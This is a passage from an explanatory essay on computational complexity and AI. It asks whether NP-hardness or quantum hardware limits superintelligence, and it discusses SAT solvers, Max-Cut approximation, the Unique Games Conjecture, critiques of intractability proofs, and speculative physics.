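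Chess is a useful test because its difficulty has been proved rather than conjectured. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no classical algorithm can work out in polynomial time who wins from every position of chess on an n × n board. Classical programs have nevertheless played better than any human for decades, which they can do without playing perfectly. The theorem also describes how the difficulty grows as boards get larger, while the ordinary board has only 64 squares. Spiropulu and Neven find it plausible that a quantum AI would one day beat a classical one at chess or Go, but even then the classical program would be far stronger than any person.

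### Why worst cases often don't matter

NP-hardness concerns the difficulty of solving a problem exactly on every input, including the hardest ones. But engineers who check chip designs routinely give SAT solvers formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables, and the solvers often finish. This is possible because most modern solvers combine backtracking with clause learning. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination.

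In the seven-condition formula, setting x and y to false leads to a contradiction, so the solver adds the condition (x or y). If x stays false, y must now be true, but that also leads to a contradiction, so the solver fixes x as true. In a formula with a million other variables, those few steps would rule out half of the assignments, because the solver would never try a false x again.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3² + 4² = 5², is all one color, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A plain Grover search through the 2^7825 colorings of the larger set would need about 2^3912 rounds, while the classical solvers took about two days on 800 processor cores. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues solved a traveling salesman problem with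 85,900 points on a computer chip. They found the shortest tour and proved it optimal, although the best general algorithm would take about 2^85,900 steps.

SAT solvers also fail on some small formulas. For example, they struggle to prove that a random 3-SAT formula with about 4.27 conditions per variable has no solution once it has more than several hundred variables. Another example is a formula stating that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no sharing. Counting the pigeons shows at once that this is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning in the two steps above needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A problem that is hard for one method can therefore be easy for another, and an intelligent system can switch methods.

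Protein folding shows why the inputs that matter in practice may be easier than the worst case. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is NP-hard even in simplified models. In his 2005 survey, Aaronson suggests that natural proteins probably evolved to avoid getting stuck in the wrong shape, since a protein that folds unpredictably can harm the organism. An artificial protein built to encode a hard 3-SAT formula would not have evolved this way and might not fold reliably. The AI program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins well on classical hardware. Spiropulu and Neven point out that it does less well where data are scarce, for example on proteins bound to a membrane. Quantum computers might help there by generating better data, which would not require solving an NP-hard problem.

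Designers of encryption deliberately choose problems that are hard to solve on typical inputs, not just rare ones. A superintelligence might be unable, as people are, to break a well-designed cipher by computation alone.

### When approximate answers are hard too

One objection to this defense is that finding a nearly optimal answer can also be NP-hard. Spiropulu and Neven raise this objection too, noting that even a good approximation can take impractically long to find. The standard example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible connect one part to the other.

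In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method for dividing linked points into two groups that is guaranteed to cut, on average, at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links. It places the points on a sphere, usually in many dimensions, so that linked points are as far apart as possible overall. It then slices the sphere in half through the center in a random direction. If three points are all linked to each other, the best arrangement puts them 120° apart on a circle. Any slice separates one point from the other two and cuts two of the three links, which is the most that any division can cut.

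The number 0.878 comes from the angle at which the method does worst. Two linked points at an angle θ add (1 − cos θ)/2 to the sphere's score, which is never lower than the true maximum. A random slice separates the points with probability θ/180°. At 134°, the link adds 0.847 to the score, but the slice cuts it with a probability of only 0.744, and 0.744/0.847 is 0.878. At every other angle, the ratio is at least about as high.

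For three decades nobody found an efficient method with a better guarantee. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to explain why. A unique game is a network in which each point needs a label, and each link has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some labeling obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because the label of one point determines the labels of all the points connected to it. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard when even the best labeling breaks a few rules. With enough possible labels, it should be NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labeling obeys 99% of the rules from games in which no labeling obeys even 1%, and the same should hold for percentages still closer to 100 and 0.

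An OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and the company released the proof on October 6, 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimization problems, the result makes it NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than methods like Goemans and Williamson's provide. Complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz noted that the OpenAI paper also contains direct proofs for Max-Cut and related problems that don't rely on unique games. Guaranteeing any fraction of the maximum cut above 0.878 on every network is therefore NP-hard. Before this, the best proven threshold was 16/17, or about 0.941. An efficient quantum algorithm that guaranteed even 0.88 would put all of NP inside BQP.

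In 3-SAT, an assignment chosen by coin tosses meets 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when some assignment meets every condition.

The objection is correct that approximation does not remove NP-hardness in general. But these results concern guarantees for every possible network or formula, so they describe worst cases. A program can get 99% of the maximum on the networks a company actually has without guaranteeing it on all networks. Some NP-hard problems are also easy to approximate even in the worst case. For points on a map, an efficient classical algorithm from the 1990s finds a traveling salesman tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest.

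### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues give the most developed version of the sceptics' argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim to prove that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. They conclude that any system companies build in the near future can at best be a "decoy".

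The engineer works under very favorable conditions. They can use any learning method and draw as many error-free examples of human behavior as time allows. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The resulting program must be no longer than a set length, and it only has to choose a suitable behavior in new situations slightly more often than a random choice would.

The proof uses a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara about data in which each example has a yes-or-no label. Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard, if the translation from other problems may use randomness, to tell apart data whose labels some short program predicts perfectly and data whose labels no short program predicts noticeably better than a coin toss. A fast method for learning human-like behavior could do this. One could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples, where it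 would beat a coin toss only if the labels were predictable. Such a method would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. A fast quantum learner would do the same, so quantum hardware would not make this learning fast unless BQP contains NP.

Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He mainly argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every possible source of examples, including sources constructed to encode hard 3-SAT formulas. It does not show that human behavior, which is one particular source, is among the hard ones.

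Guerzhoy also sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to prove things about, and it would have to account for each learning system's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A system whose biases suit human behavior could learn that behavior quickly and still fail on artificial data.

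His main criticism seems decisive. If the argument worked for human behavior, it would also apply to handwritten digits, with images as the situations and the digits from 0 to 9 as the behaviors, yet programs learned to read handwritten digits decades ago. Writing is itself a human behavior, and language models predict the next word of it far more often than a random choice would. Defenders of the theorem can fairly reply that nobody has proved that the rest of human behavior is as easy to learn. But that leaves open a question that van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have settled.

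The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had made a broader case against such arguments in his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, first published in 2014. He accepts the theorems of complexity theory but denies that they limit what AI can do in the world. Besides the points about worst cases and approximation, he argues that two systems can differ greatly in speed and resources even if both face the same exponential growth. Small advantages on individual tasks can also have large effects, especially if they compound or many copies of a system share them. For example, a planner that did 1% better at each of 1,000 successive decisions, with the gains multiplying, would end up about 21,000 times ahead.

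That reply also has limits, because extra speed helps very little on a task that really takes 2^n steps. If every important task were like that, a much faster mind would not be much more capable, and the sceptics would be close to right. Gwern's argument holds only if many important tasks are easier than that, or if small gains on them add up. AI's record in mathematics is good evidence that at least some important tasks are easier.

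### What AI has done without quantum hardware

Deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length limit is an NP-complete problem. If the popular argument were right, classical AI should have stopped making progress on finding proofs.

In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. The solution is 166 pages long, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that it cost at least $15 million or so in computing. In October OpenAI released 372 results on the same day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently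 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines in the proof assistant Lean.

All these models ran on classical chips, and they cannot have succeeded by anything like exhaustive search. If a proof has only 1,000 steps, with two options at each step, there are 2^1000 possible proofs, and a Grover search through them would take about 2^500 rounds, or 3 × 10^150. The models must have used structure in the mathematics to avoid almost all of those possibilities. Grover's algorithm only speeds up exhaustive search, so it would not have been a substitute for using that structure.

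These results contradict Chapman's prediction more directly than any theorem does. In 2020 he said that artificial neural networks had had "very limited success" because the brain is not an electrical computer. The systems that proved the Riemann hypothesis are artificial neural networks that don't simulate brain chemistry.

The results are successes on particular problems, and we can infer little from them about how many others the models failed to solve. They don't show that classical AI can find every short proof efficiently, which would mean P = NP. P versus NP, which Aaronson now calls the "Final Boss", is still open. Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well because a computer can check each proof, while nobody can check a business plan or a peace treaty that way. Aaronson thinks the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, has already begun but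 is "wildly unevenly distributed". Whether or not he is right, classical hardware has been enough for superhuman results in at least one field that people once thought required the highest intelligence.

Spiropulu and Neven also make an argument that avoids these objections because it doesn't depend on NP-hard problems. They write that the laws of physics determine which computations are possible, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest kind of computation that physics allows. An AI system with access to a quantum computer can do everything that one without it can, and it could simulate molecules and materials much faster. But it could use the quantum computer as a laboratory instrument while continuing to run on ordinary chips. The argument gives a good reason to expect AI to use quantum computers, but not to expect superintelligence to require them.

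### Could an AI find a new algorithm?

Defenders of the popular argument can still reply that an advanced AI might discover an efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems that people have missed. No proof rules out such an algorithm, and two results from 2026 make the possibility harder to dismiss. AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most specialists had relied on, and found a quantum algorithm for structured lattices that was much faster than experts expected.

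The October release also included a proof by OpenAI's model that a suitable classical oracle could let a quantum computer efficiently carry out any operation on n qubits. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed the question in 2007, and Aaronson says most researchers expected the opposite answer. The proof doesn't include an efficient way to build the oracle, so it gives no fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. It does show that experts can be wrong about the limits of quantum computers.

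But this reply reverses the popular argument. If an AI running on classical chips discovered an efficient quantum algorithm for 3-SAT, it would already be better than every human researcher at one of the hardest problems in computer science. Quantum hardware would then make an already very capable system more capable. The AI might also find a classical algorithm instead, in which case solving NP-complete problems efficiently would not require a quantum computer.

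### Could new physics solve NP-complete problems?

Spiropulu and Neven also suggest that future AI might use undiscovered physics, perhaps from a theory of quantum gravity. Aaronson's 2005 survey examines several changes to known physics that would make NP-complete problems easy.

One is to make quantum mechanics slightly nonlinear. Suppose a quantum computer evaluates the seven-condition formula on all eight assignments and writes the result into an extra qubit. It then applies Hadamard gates to the other three qubits and measures them. With probability 78%, all three read 0. The extra qubit then has amplitudes in the ratio 7 to 1, because seven assignments fail and one works. If no assignment worked, the ratio would be 8 to 0.

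With 100 variables and one solution, the two possible states of the extra qubit differ by an angle of only about 1/2^100. Ordinary quantum operations are linear and can't increase that angle. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that certain nonlinear operations could increase it exponentially. If each operation doubled the angle, about 100 of them would make the states easy to tell apart.

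Aaronson was not convinced that this would work on a real machine, because an operation that magnifies a tiny signal can also magnify a tiny error, and the usual error correction no longer applies. Most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would also allow messages to travel faster than light. Experiments have found no nonlinearity. In 1989 physicists at the US standards institute in Boulder, Colorado, measured beryllium ions precisely enough to show that any nonlinear effect of one kind is at most a few parts in 10^27 of the nucleus's binding energy per particle.

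A closed timelike curve, a path through space and time that returns to its own past, would be even more powerful. Aaronson describes a simple program for one that receives an assignment from the future and checks it. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the program sends it back unchanged. Otherwise, it sends back the next one in order. In the seven-condition example, 000 becomes 001, 001 becomes 010, and so on, but 101 stays 101. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that whatever enters such a loop must be statistically the same as what leaves it. Only 101 with certainty meets this requirement, so the right answer appears after a single check.

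This method doesn't need a quantum computer. In 2008 Aaronson and John Watrous proved that under Deutsch's rule, classical and quantum computers with closed timelike curves can both efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Nobody has observed a closed timelike curve or knows how to make one.

A less exotic idea, based on relativity, is to leave a classical computer running and travel at close to the speed of light until it finishes. Exhaustive search over 100 variables takes about 40 trillion years at a billion trials a second. For only one year to pass on board during that time, a spaceship would need as much energy per kilogram as the Sun emits in more than two and a half hours. Each additional variable would double the energy required.

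Another change to physics would speed up search further, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with the number of variables. In some theories, particles follow definite but hidden paths. Aaronson showed that a computer that could read the whole history of those hidden values would still need about N^(1/3) steps to search a black box with N candidates. For 100 variables, that is about 10 billion steps, far fewer than the 2^50 that Grover's algorithm needs.

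Aaronson proposes treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics, like the ban on perpetual motion machines. Any theory that made these problems easy would then be suspect. He presents this as a working assumption that experiments could overturn, not as a proof. For example, he says that even in 10^80 seconds, no physical procedure should be able to decide in general whether a network of 100 million points contains 10 million that are all linked to each other. In 2005 he described "exponential time" as shorthand for such statements. The algorithms of October 2026 showed that the shorthand was wrong for this problem, but they are far too slow at that size to affect the statement itself.
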